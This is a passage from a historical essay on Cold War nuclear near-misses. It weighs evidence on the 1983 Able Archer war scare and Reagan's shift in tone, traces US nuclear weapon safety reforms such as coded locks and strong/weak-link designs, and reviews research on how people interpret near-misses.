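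Most of the other reported reactions come from the board's report, though the account of higher readiness at missile sites comes from later interviews with Soviet officers. For nearly all of these reactions, there is a possible innocent explanation or the evidence for them is incomplete.

| Reported Soviet measure | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Armed fighter-bombers at 30 minutes' notice in East Germany | No released document confirms which weapons they carried |
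| Preparations to use nuclear weapons in Poland | The original intelligence report is still secret |
| Helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to units | Censors removed the surrounding details |
| No routine flying from 4 to 10 November | A national holiday fell on 7 November |
| More than 36 intelligence flights, well above the usual number | Soviet forces monitored every such exercise |
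| Telegrams on 8 or 9 November asking officers in Western Europe about alerts at American bases | Historians have not found a copy |
| Higher readiness and launch drills at some missile sites | Commanders told the crews that the reason was the holiday |

### Two American readings

American analysts first reviewed all this in a Special National Intelligence Estimate of May 1984, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies. Its main author, Fritz Ermarth of the CIA, concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". He thought Soviet talk of war was propaganda meant to turn Western opinion against new American missiles in Europe. He argued that if Soviet leaders had expected an attack, they would have mobilised far more of their forces instead of putting only selected air units on alert.

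The board found this much too confident. Ermarth had not said which precautions he would have expected the Soviets to take if their fear had been real, so it was hard to tell what evidence would have changed his mind. He also admitted knowing too little about how the Soviets had interpreted recent NATO exercises. American intelligence had been slow to notice even the halt in routine flying, so the board doubted that it would have detected a secret mobilisation.

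The board concluded that the Americans might unintentionally have put their relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It thought some Soviet forces had been preparing either to strike first or to retaliate against a NATO attack, but the evidence did not show which. The board also admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge". Its main complaint was that Reagan had received one firm answer instead of several possibilities and the risks of each.

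Intelligence officials also suggested reasons for the alert that had little to do with fear of an attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency blamed the struggle for power around ageing Soviet leaders. CIA staff suggested that Andropov had won the generals' support by promising them more money and better preparation for war. Some analysts thought the Soviets wanted the Americans to notice the alert and adopt a softer line. Miles also thinks it was partly a reminder that the Soviet Union was ready. But the board found that Soviet commanders had ordered many of the measures secretly, to avoid detection, so those measures would have been of little use as a signal.

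### The view from the East

Miles's best argument is that American intelligence can show what Soviet aircraft did, but finding out what Soviet leaders believed requires Soviet and East European sources. Gordon Barrass, a former British intelligence official, and the historians Mark Kramer and Vojtech Mastny had already used such sources to question the near-miss account. More scholars support that account, and Miles's footnote listing them runs to 33 lines, according to a review for H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum. Miles thinks most of them rely, directly or indirectly, on one man, the Soviet defector Oleg Gordievsky.

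Miles found in the East European archives that officials understood the exercise well and did not seem frightened by it. The East German defence minister told his country's leader that it would go much as it had in previous years. East German officers knew the script in advance, and wrote that the nuclear part reflected the aims of the exercise rather than NATO's view of the world. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page in its report on the autumn exercises.

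These papers are less decisive than they look, because none records what officials thought during the exercise. The defence minister gave his briefing in mid-September, before the exercise. The East German overview also looked ahead, and it is titled for a different exercise, Wintex/Cimex 83, though Miles says it covers both. The Czechoslovak report dates from 1984, when everyone knew that NATO had not attacked. The surviving archives are also selective. Mastny points out that the Stasi shredded many files in late 1989 but spared those that made its agents look competent or cast them as peacemakers.

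Interviews with Soviet officials fill part of the gap. Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said commanders knew that NATO was holding an exercise and not planning a nuclear strike. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on nuclear doctrine, remembered a "period of great tension" but no war scare. Another General Staff officer said this confidence came partly from Soviet listeners, who monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise an order to fire. Retired generals might not want to admit they had been frightened, but many of those interviewed talked freely about how dangerous the situation had been when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that September.

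The record of the Politburo, the small group that ran the Soviet Union, is harder to dismiss. It held an emergency meeting about the airliner on 2 September, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the Politburo never discussed the exercise. Andropov was too ill to attend and could in theory have taken decisions from his sickbed, but his security staff remembered no emergency visits. A pre-emptive strike would have needed the Politburo's involvement, so this is strong evidence that the leadership was not considering one.

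Miles also argues, less convincingly, from the timing of the alert. He says it ended on 9 November, the day the script turned nuclear, and that nobody who feared an attack would have relaxed then. But the board found that the alert had ended by 11 November, and elsewhere in his article Miles dates the nuclear phase from 7 November. If either date is right, the alert overlapped with the nuclear phase.

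There is also some Soviet evidence of fear. In February 1984, a colonel reviewing NATO's 1983 exercises in the General Staff's confidential journal wrote that they had come so close to real combat conditions that it was hard to tell training from preparation for large-scale aggression. The National Security Archive (2025) treats the article as support for a real war scare. Soviet ministers were saying much the same in public as propaganda, but an officer writing for other officers had less reason to pretend.

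### What the Perroots memorandum added

The release of Perroots's memorandum in February 2021 revived the argument. Jones and Hoffman (2021) wrote in *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany had been loaded with nuclear bombs. The memorandum does not quite support this. Perroots's evidence on East Germany was an order to arm aircraft and an inference about one squadron. His explicit reference to nuclear weapons was to preparations in Poland.

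Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, replied within a month that none of this proved that live nuclear weapons were on the aircraft. He was right, but he did not mention the message about Poland. He also argued that Perroots changed his mind years later because of Gordievsky's revelations rather than new information about what Soviet forces had done. The memorandum contradicts him. Perroots wrote that the message of December 1983 had already made the picture "much more ominous", and that he had spent the next six months trying to interest colleagues in it. Gordievsky's reports added to his worry when he read them in 1985. Perroots also stressed that Gordievsky knew nothing of the air alert, so the evidence for it does not depend on Gordievsky's reports.

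Miles is probably right that nobody in the Kremlin was about to order a first strike. But the board was also right that the air alert was real and unusual, and that the Americans responsible for reacting to it did not understand it. Whether the episode counts as a near-miss depends on what would have happened if Minter had put his aircraft on alert. Each side would then have seen the other preparing for war, with Soviet aircraft half an hour or less from take-off. Perroots wrote that it was uncertain how close to war they had come "or even if that was a possibility at all".

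The Soviet General Staff and KGB records for November 1983, which are the documents most likely to settle the matter, remain closed, so historians cannot see who proposed the alert or what reason he gave. In the West, censors have removed most of the intercepted communications from the board's report, and the British government has released only the first page of its main study of the alert, *The Detection of Soviet Preparations for War Against NATO*.

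### London, Washington and the public

Gordievsky, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in London who had been spying for Britain for years, told his British handlers that his headquarters was growing more fearful of the West. During the exercise he saw the telegram of 8 or 9 November, which wrongly reported an alert at American bases. In a book published in 1990, he recalled that Moscow had thought the countdown to nuclear war might have begun. But he had told his debriefers in 1985 that he had never believed in the threat himself and that RYaN might have been a ploy in Soviet internal politics. Much later he described the exercise as a sign of growing paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

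British officials took his reports seriously. In the spring of 1984 Thatcher asked how Britain could discuss Soviet fears with the Americans and reduce the risk that Moscow would misread a NATO exercise. According to Jones and colleagues, the British ambassador raised the matter with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, whose intelligence staff gave a sceptical account designed to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that the Foreign Office was using the reports to make Reagan tone down his speeches and delay the new missiles.

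British concern led to Ermarth's estimate of May 1984. The State Department then asked for a less secret version to give to Britain and other allies, including governments that had taken part in Able Archer. The National Security Archive (2013) compared the two versions and found that the one for allies omitted every reference to the exercise and the Soviet reaction to it.

The first public accounts came in 1988, when the journalist Gordon Brook-Shepherd wrote about Gordievsky in a British newspaper and then in *The Storm Birds*, a book about Soviet defectors. He wrote that the Soviet leadership had "pressed what came close to a panic button". By then Reagan and Gorbachev had signed a treaty to scrap the missiles that had caused much of the tension. The reporter Don Oberdorfer revealed in 1991 that the advisory board had written a secret report, but the National Security Archive did not obtain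 it until October 2015, more than a decade after first requesting it.

The government has since withdrawn part of what it disclosed. After an appeals court ruled in 2024 that the CIA could withhold the original of Perroots's memorandum, the State Department republished its history without the 15-page appendix that contained the memorandum's text. The department did not announce the deletion, which *The Washington Post* reported in November 2025. The National Security Archive had kept a copy and put it online.

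### Reagan's change of tone

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a televised speech that surprised many people who remembered him calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire" ten months earlier. He said the two countries shared an interest in avoiding war and reducing their weapons, and he imagined two ordinary couples, one Soviet and one American, sheltering from the rain and finding how much they had in common.

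In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argued that Able Archer contributed to a change in Reagan's Soviet policy. She argued that Reagan changed first, and quickly. Gorbachev, whom many people credited with the improvement in relations, did not take power until March 1985, fourteen months after Reagan's speech of January 1984. Before the speech, Reagan's officials had mostly described the danger as Soviet aggression, but afterwards they also talked about misunderstanding and accidental war. Fischer attributed the change to Reagan's long-standing horror of nuclear weapons, which several experiences had sharpened in the autumn of 1983, and she considered Able Archer an important one.

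The best evidence for this is Reagan's diary for 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise. He wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, said in 2009 that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November, and that they had discussed it several times, including on Air Force One.

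It is hard to see what they could have discussed, because officials in Washington did not learn the full extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise ended. State Department historians found one item in an intelligence bulletin of 10 November, but no other record that anyone had told Reagan or his senior officials about the alert or about fears of a first strike. They concluded that what prompted the diary entry "remains unclear". Their own volume contains a likely source, a memorandum McFarlane sent Reagan on 16 November reporting that visitors returning from the Soviet Union had uniformly described a high level of anxiety there. Reagan could have learned that the Soviets were afraid without hearing about Able Archer.

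McFarlane had told a different story in 1988, when his memory was fresher. He said he had discussed Gordievsky's reports with Reagan several times, and that Reagan had regarded them as part of a Soviet propaganda campaign. By his account, either the Soviets were paranoid in ways that Americans "could not let bother us", or they were pretending to be afraid, which was an even better reason to ignore them. McFarlane called the January speech a natural step in a long-planned shift from building up American strength in the first term to diplomacy in the second. The National Security Archive objects that the diary contradicts him. The diary does show that Reagan was moved, but not that he changed his policy because of the exercise.

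Some evidence suggests that the shift began earlier. On 17 January 1983 Reagan signed a directive on policy towards the Soviet Union, to which the State Department traces a four-part agenda of arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and relations between the two countries. That February he met privately with the Soviet ambassador, in a meeting that his secretary of state, George Shultz, had arranged. He gave his "evil empire" speech only weeks later, so the agenda had not yet changed his tone. Fischer's argument could still hold if Able Archer only sped up a change already under way, but "reversal" would then be too strong a word.

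Other influences could have had the same effect. In October Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which left him "greatly depressed". On the day of his diary entry about Soviet paranoia, he also received a briefing on American plans for nuclear war. He faced an election in 1984, and his military build-up had made him more confident about negotiating. The advice he was getting also gave no sign of a narrow escape. In January Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on his staff, wrote that the Soviet leadership was "not overly nervous" about an immediate clash but was worried about the balance of power in five or ten years.

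Two of Reagan's remarks about the war scare came after the speech, so they cannot explain it. On 14 June 1984 he wrote in his diary that perhaps the Soviets "are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he would like to explore this with them in person. Five days later William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent him a memorandum listing "a rather stunning array of indicators" of Soviet military activity. Casey thought the measures had cost too much to be bluster. Reagan said the events were "really scary". The next day, Ermarth and a colleague suggested that Casey tell other officials he had not meant to warn of any immediate danger.

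These remarks suggest that intelligence about Soviet fear may have strengthened Reagan's wish to meet a Soviet leader. Gordievsky's fuller account did not lead to Reagan's first summit with Gorbachev in November 1985, because it reached American officials in October and the two governments had announced the summit in July. On the available evidence, Able Archer was at most one of several influences on Reagan, and it is unclear whether he knew of the Soviet alert before his January speech.

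If Able Archer influenced Reagan, it did so as a personal experience, which Kingdon counted as a kind of focusing event. Birkland's definition excludes such experiences, and Able Archer would not meet it anyway, because officials knew of the danger years before the public did. A president could act on a secret fear without outside pressure, but he could also ignore it. Voters who watched Reagan's speech in January 1984 could not ask him about a Soviet alert two months earlier, because they did not know about it.

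## What did officials change out of public view?

Weapons engineers often acted on dangers that the public had not heard of, whether or not Reagan did. From the late 1950s to 1990, they redesigned the switches, locks and wiring of American nuclear weapons with little public attention. They corrected some faults within months, but others stayed in weapons on alert for more than fifteen years after engineers asked for changes.

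Two insiders wrote histories of this work, both secret at first. Brodie's 1987 review repeated the old mistake about the explosive at Goldsboro. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, covered 1949 to 1996 in much more detail. He had taken charge of Sandia's nuclear safety department in 1968, so he was describing disputes he had taken part in, and the National Security Archive notes that a complete history would need more material from the Pentagon and the military commands. Government rules classified anything about Goldsboro beyond the Pentagon's published summary of the accident, so he reprinted the summary.

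### The safety studies of 1959 and 1961

The first big study began in July 1957 with a request from Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, rather than with an accident. He asked the Atomic Energy Commission to look for ways to make nuclear weapons safer. Sealed-pit weapons were entering service, and SAC was starting to keep loaded bombers ready on the ground. Carl Carlson, who did the work at Sandia, tried to learn from earlier accidents but found little data, no deep understanding of what had happened and no channel for telling Sandia's engineers about future ones. According to the National Security Archive, his February 1959 report called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" because making a weapon useful meant giving up some safety.

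Carlson thought the electrical systems offered the best chance of improvement. A crew member could arm a bomb with two simple operations at a single control box. Sandia's remedy was a separate readiness switch, which engineers nicknamed the war-peace switch. The Goldsboro bomber later carried one, but according to Stevens, SAC's bombers received the switch in 1959, so it was not a response to that accident. It protected against a careless or disturbed crew member, but not against a short circuit further along the wire.

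Goldsboro did speed up one repair. Bombs of the same type were withdrawn from deployment and stored until technicians had fitted the modification that de Montmollin and Hoagland wanted. As with NORAD's test facility, the fix predated the near-miss. Sandia had designed it after an earlier safety review, and SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, had complained about the lanyards in February 1959 because he wanted an arrangement better suited to his operations. Stevens adds that nobody had a procedure for checking whether such modifications reached the weapons on time.

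Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) appeared in October, nine months after the crash. It examined how "widely deployed maximum readiness weapon systems" affected safety, and much of it dealt with people who might set off a weapon deliberately. It recommended that nobody have access to a weapon while alone. Its first design principle was to place several components that responded to different conditions between the detonators and any source of energy. The principle was sound, but Stevens, who completed the report, later admitted that weapon designers took another six years to fully appreciate the threat from accidents.

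In 1962, officials had a strong hint that a wiring fault could arm a bomb. Crews at an overseas base unloaded four hydrogen bombs from an aircraft that had been on alert and found their arm/safe switches set to "arm". Paul Souder, a Sandia engineer, spent seven months tracing the cause. A loose nut in one of the aircraft's junction boxes had connected an unused heating circuit to the arming line, so current had reached the bombs without passing through the cockpit controls. Parker Jones later worried that this could happen when an aircraft broke up, but this aircraft was intact. The Pentagon did not count the event as an accident, so it was not required to send investigators.

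### A lock for weapons in Europe

The documents suggest that the United States introduced the permissive action link (PAL) mainly because of its nuclear weapons in Europe, although people often credit Goldsboro. The PAL is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In 1960 the United States began to station many more nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, whose own aircraft and missiles would deliver them in a war. Americans were supposed to keep custody until then. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases that December and returned very critical of the arrangements.

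Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos, went with them as scientific adviser. Earlier that year two Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Donald Cotter, had told him about a coded switch invented by a colleague, Donald Wilkes. Many weapons had a safety switch that closed only when it sensed the motion of a launch or a fall. Soldiers would place nuclear demolition charges by hand, without this motion, so Wilkes had devised an artificial signal to replace it. Agnew realised that such a switch could also keep people from using a weapon without permission. This is a good example of Kingdon's policy stream, in which a solution developed for one problem is applied to another.

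The tour took place a month before the Goldsboro crash. Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, had already suggested "some form of lock sealed inside the warhead" in 1958.

The first PAL was an electrically driven switch inside the weapon's case. It normally stood open, so an arming signal could not get through the circuit. After an order and a code had come down from the president, the crew connected a controller and sent the code into the weapon as a series of electrical pulses. The right series closed the switch. The crew had to do this on the ground, before committing the weapon to a target, and the other safety switches remained open afterwards.

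In 1961 and the following winter, three secret committees studied whether to put coded locks on nuclear weapons, and some of their studies concluded that guards and other security measures were enough. The armed services disliked the locks' original name, prescribed action link, and had it changed to permissive action link (PAL). On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy signed a directive requiring PALs on American nuclear weapons that supported NATO, but not on those carried by bombers flying from North Carolina.

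Sandia also kept locks separate from safety devices because the two need to operate at different times. Stevens explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, whereas a lock should open as soon as a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. A PAL would have added one more open switch to the Goldsboro bombs, but its designers meant it to stop unauthorised people rather than to protect against crashes.

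The crash may still have made the new administration more receptive, since it happened four days after Kennedy took office. McNamara did use it to argue for presidential control, but the meeting at which he is known to have done so took place in January 1963, seven months after the directive. The evidence suggests that Goldsboro played at most a supporting role.

### One in a million, per what?

In the mid-1960s a typical weapon specification limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion caused by a failed component to one in a million. It left unclear whether this limit applied to each weapon, each year or the whole arsenal. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, the Military Liaison Committee, thought this was politically dangerous. If the limit applied to each of about 10,000 weapons, the chance of an explosion somewhere could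 be as high as one in a hundred. Sandia's engineers said they had meant one in a million for each weapon involved in an accident.

Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 set two limits on explosions before launch.

| Conditions | Limit for each warhead | What the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operations | 1 in 1,000,000,000 "per warhead lifetime" | 1 in 100,000 for 10,000 warheads over their lifetimes |
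| Abnormal conditions, such as a fire or crash | 1 in 1,000,000 "per warhead exposure or accident" | 1 in 250,000 for a crash involving four warheads |

The United States had about 30,000 nuclear warheads at the time, so the normal limit allowed a chance of about 1 in 33,000 across the arsenal over the warheads' lifetimes.

The National Security Archive, summarising Brodie, describes the standard differently, as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more, in normal or abnormal conditions. The two versions agree for normal conditions if a warhead lasts ten years, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 over the arsenal's lifetime is then one in a million a year. They generally differ for accidents, because the annual risk depends on how many warheads are in accidents that year. If each of the 32 accidents on the Pentagon's list had involved four weapons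 that only just met Walske's limit, the 128 exposures would have added up to a chance of about 1 in 7,800.

The warhead standard also covered only malfunctions in the warhead's own parts, not a person deliberately arming the weapon or a missile sending it a false signal. No one could confirm the figures by experiment, because to be 95 per cent confident that a design met the accident limit, engineers would have had to put about three million warheads through accidents without a nuclear explosion. Walske nevertheless wrote that he did not expect the standards to add to development time or cost.

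Along with the secret near-misses, two accidents that could not be kept secret contributed to these standards. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, and in January 1968 another crashed near Thule, Greenland. Each B-52 carried four hydrogen bombs, and in both accidents conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium. The National Security Archive credits the accidents with setting off the safety review. Stevens dates the discussion of numerical limits to 1967, so Thule cannot have started it, but that crash came seven weeks before Walske's letter and may have added urgency.

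### Strong links and weak links

In 1968 Sandia put Stevens in charge of a new department to find a better approach to safety. His staff first tried to calculate by computer how an electrical system might fail in an accident. To avoid using secret drawings, they tested their program on the circuits of an imaginary electric stove, in a project they called HOTPOINT. Even the stove could fail in far too many ways for anyone to examine.

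Experiments then showed that circuit diagrams were unreliable in a fire. The plastics that insulated wires and circuit boards charred when hot enough and began to conduct electricity, so current could flow between circuits that had no connection on the diagram. After one such test, Sandia's managers had production of a nuclear warhead for the Walleye glide bomb stopped and recalled the existing warheads, of which there were only about five, for changes.

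By mid-1969 the department had given up trying to predict everything that might happen in a burning bomb. It looked instead for a design in which only a few parts mattered and those parts behaved predictably.

The design puts the firing set and other critical parts in an exclusion region, a space enclosed by a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. A deliberate firing signal enters through a strong link, a tough switch that closes only when it receives a distinctive pattern of pulses. A wire that accidentally delivers 28 volts does not produce that pattern. Because a hot enough fire will eventually destroy any switch, the designers add a weak link inside the barrier. The weapon cannot produce a nuclear explosion without this part, which is built to fail at a lower temperature than the strong link and so fails first in a fire.

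In *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, Donnell (2011) calls the three principles isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, and writes that Sandia learned from accidents, incidents and tests. The design addresses Jones's criticism of the Goldsboro bomb almost exactly, because a short circuit would send a strong link the wrong signal.

Sandia briefed the Pentagon on the idea in late 1970. The first weapons to use it entered the arsenal around 1976 or 1977, and by about the start of 1991 just over half the arsenal had it.

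### The Fowler letter

That slow spread worried Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He concluded that the older bombs on aircraft were a serious risk. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61 7 Bomb*, aircraft came first in the safety review of that time because arm/safe switches had often given trouble and aircraft had a history of accidents with nuclear weapons on board. The near-misses therefore did influence what engineers wanted to change.

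Peurifoy first met resistance within his own laboratory, Sandia. In February 1974 his staff proposed fitting the new safety system to older bombs, but some of Sandia's senior managers were indifferent and others were opposed. According to Stevens, opponents argued that the proposal would imply that Sandia had been imperfect, that newer weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. In April Peurifoy and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, took the case to Major General Ernest Graves, who directed military work at the Atomic Energy Commission. Graves listened but did not act.

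They decided to put their concerns on the record. On 15 November 1974 Fowler signed a letter to Graves recommending that the government retire or modify seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others over the next decade. In the meantime, he wrote, aircraft should carry these weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". He also wanted the Commission to warn the secretary of defense.

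Stevens describes the response as mostly delay through requests for more studies. Sandia's engineers began showing officials parts that had been through fires and crushing tests, in a presentation called the Burned-Board Briefing. Graves reacted angrily, as did Cotter, who had helped promote PALs at Sandia but was by then the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons. About 5,000 people had seen the briefing by 1990.

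The main official response was a joint study, begun in 1975, by the Pentagon and the agency that had replaced the Commission. Brodie's review describes what followed. The study could not predict how likely a nuclear explosion was in some kinds of accident, or even show how unsafe a particular weapon was. One possible conclusion was that the whole arsenal needed replacing, but senior officials preferred to do more studies and wait for better weapons, on the grounds that no accidental nuclear explosion had yet happened.

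Their argument had some merit, since modifying weapons was expensive, replacements were on the way, and taking bombers off alert would have weakened the force meant to deter a Soviet attack. But only a disaster could have refuted it, which was also the weakness of Harold Brown's reassurance about NORAD. It also put the burden of proof on the engineers. They could show that old weapons behaved unpredictably in a fire, but officials wanted to know how dangerous this was, and nobody could calculate that.

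Further studies at Sandia identified four weapons that needed attention on a "time urgent" basis: the B28 and B53 hydrogen bombs, the warhead of the Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile, and the Genie air-to-air rocket. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979. It made some improvements, but Brodie still had concerns about the same four weapons eight years later.

### The W69 comes off alert

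The argument finally became public because of the W69, a warhead that lacked the new safety system. B-52s on alert carried it on the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM). On 15 September 1980, an engine fire broke out on a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Eight years later, an expert witness told a closed Senate hearing that a different wind might have caused a disaster worse than Chernobyl.

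In 1988 the Department of Energy, which by then ran the weapons laboratories, commissioned a review of its safety programme from a panel led by Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer. The panel found that attention to safety had waned. According to the National Security Archive, one example was the W69 warhead. Senior officials in the Energy and Defense departments had been evasive when people raised questions about it.

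It took more than Moe's report to get the missiles off alert. In 1989 Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who was visiting Sandia, and Glenn took the matter to the secretary of energy. Laboratory directors then testified to Congress, and in the spring of 1990 *The Washington Post* published leaked information about the weapon's problems. In June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles temporarily removed from alert aircraft, and by the end of the year he had permanently banned loading them on alert B-52s in peacetime.

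The House Armed Services Committee had meanwhile asked three physicists to examine the arsenal's safety. Sidney Drell chaired the panel, which included John Foster, a former weapons laboratory director who had been among the first to propose coded locks. In December 1990 they recommended fitting the whole arsenal with the new electrical safety system and with conventional explosives that were much harder to set off by accident.

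Cheney probably had reasons besides publicity for his decision. The Berlin Wall had fallen in November 1989, and alert bombers were losing much of their purpose. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert. But the engineers' evidence had been available inside the government for years, and the decision on the W69 came within weeks of the newspaper stories. Glenn and the *Post* made it harder for officials to order another study.

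### Agreements with Moscow

The same question of cause arises with three agreements between Washington and Moscow. In the first, signed on 30 September 1971, each side promised to guard against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each side also agreed to tell the other immediately about an unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear explosion, or about unidentified objects on its warning systems, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. It would also give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

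This agreement came out of the arms control talks that had begun in 1969. Palomares and Thule had shown that an American accident could become an international problem, and probably helped make the subject seem worth negotiating. Soviet negotiators were also concerned that a third country might provoke a war. The agreement does not mention any particular accident, and it predates the NORAD alarms and the events of 1983. It also left each government to decide whether an event had created a risk of war. When Brezhnev complained about the NORAD alarm in 1979, the United States replied that there had been no cause for concern.

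The second agreement, of 15 September 1987, set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the two capitals to exchange notifications. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had campaigned for such centres since the early 1980s. One of their main fears was that one superpower would mistake a nuclear explosion set off by terrorists or a third country for an attack by the other. The NORAD alarms were recent enough to have helped their case, but better relations under Reagan and Gorbachev did more to make an agreement possible. American officials cannot have been responding to Petrov's alarm, because they did not know about it.

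The third, signed on 31 May 1988, required at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range land-based missile or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the launch and landing areas. Such notice would have made the Soviet training launch that worried NORAD in March 1980 easier to recognise. It could not prevent false alarms caused by a faulty chip or reflected sunlight.

These agreements reflect a general fear of accidental war more clearly than lessons from any one near-miss. They improved communication but did not require either side to keep fewer weapons on alert.

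### Faulty parts and alert forces

Experts working in secret could be very effective when a problem had a technical solution. In 1962 Sandia discovered that signals from friendly radio and radar equipment might trigger a safety device in the B27 bomb. The bombs went into storage at once, and engineers replaced the part. A public campaign could not have found that fault or the loose nut that sent current to the bombs at the overseas base.

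Under a Pentagon directive of June 1960, safety groups reviewed each type of weapon together with its aircraft or missile, and members who disagreed with the majority could add a minority opinion. Stevens counted about fifty such opinions in fifteen years, more than 90 per cent of them from the Atomic Energy Commission's representative, the only civilian with a vote. In the early 1970s the civilian member, Richard Shay, argued that a knowledgeable sailor could launch a Polaris submarine missile by tampering with the metal shields around its launch circuits. Two military colleagues withdrew their support after the Navy offered some immediate changes. Shay persisted, with help from metal specialists at Sandia who showed how easily the shields could be penetrated. His opinion eventually reached Walske. The Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars, and Shay received a pay rise.

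Shay's proposal left the submarines on patrol with their missiles ready. Fowler's proposal affected many types of weapons at once and would have taken them off alert until they could be fixed or replaced. That would have reduced the armed services' readiness, which the people who had to approve the change were responsible for maintaining. Engineers could advise them but could not force a decision until Congress and the press took an interest.

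Readiness could take priority over even the new safety system. The B61-5, an early bomb with the system, was due to stand alert in Europe on old F-4 fighters, which could not send the strong link its pulse pattern in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the pattern when they entered the PAL code, which would have kept the strong link working during ordinary alert duty. The Air Force chose instead to bypass the strong link when it loaded the bomb, so the aircraft would stand alert with one of the bomb's two main safety features disabled.

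## Do people and organisations learn from near-misses?

Officials who kept older bombs on alert in the 1970s took the lack of a nuclear explosion in bomb accidents as proof that the safeguards worked. Harold Brown similarly told the public in June 1980 that the human part of the warning system had worked. Sandia's engineers concluded from the same bomb accidents that disaster had been close.

Both conclusions can be partly right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bomb has one last safety switch. Engineers think it equally likely that the switch fails in half of all crashes or in one crash in a hundred, so they put the chance of failure in a crash at 25.5 per cent. Then a bomber crashes and the switch holds. A reliable switch is more likely to hold than an unreliable one, so the engineers should trust the switch a little more and lower their estimate to about 17 per cent.

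They should also revise their estimate of how often a crash will test it. Suppose they had been 90 per cent sure that the yearly chance of such a crash was one in a thousand, and had allowed a 10 per cent possibility that it was one in ten. If a crash happens in the first year, the higher figure becomes much more likely, and their average estimate rises from about 1 per cent a year to about 9. Multiplying the two averages gives the estimated yearly risk of an explosion, which rises nearly sixfold, from 0.28 per cent to 1.6 per cent, even though the switch worked.

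The answer would be different if the engineers had already seen hundreds of such crashes, because one more would tell them little about frequency and mild reassurance would be reasonable. NORAD's staff had roughly that much experience with the sensor alerts they handled every day, but nobody had it with a bomber breaking up with two hydrogen bombs on board, or with a realistic simulated attack appearing on the live screens.

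### The spacecraft manager and the Mars rover

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested which lesson people draw from near-misses, which they defined as events in which chance helped to avert failure. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft who, short of time, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, and others that it failed. A third group read that the flaw caused trouble after launch, but that the spacecraft happened to be facing the sun in a way that let it keep sending data.

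The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, so ratings based only on the quality of those decisions would have been the same. But participants judged by results, and counted a lucky escape as a good result. They rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager whose mission failed.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near-misses affect later decisions. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to risk damaging its wheels by driving in bad weather. In one experiment, according to their online supplement, two groups saw the same failure data, but only one also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group was more willing to take the risk.

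Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these participants were simply learning from the evidence, as the engineers in the invented example did when they came to trust their switch. But they found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They speculated that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules. If they are right, giving officials an accurate probability may not be enough to make them act on it.

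Dillon, Tinsley and their colleague Matthew Cronin found a similar result for hurricanes when they asked people about buying flood insurance and evacuating before a storm. People who knew of earlier near-misses took fewer precautions, according to *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a Newswise press release on the 2011 study.

### Escape or vulnerability

A year later, the same researchers found that the effect could be reversed. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) reported that people took more risk when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen (a "resilient" near-miss), but took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near-miss). The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises in the storm season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people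 with differing experience of the hazard.

The same near-miss can be seen as an escape or as a sign of vulnerability. *Interpreting near misses*, published by AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, calls these "ways of seeing the near miss" more than kinds of near-miss. The Air Force's press releases described Goldsboro as an escape, while Parker Jones's secret memorandum described it as a sign of vulnerability.

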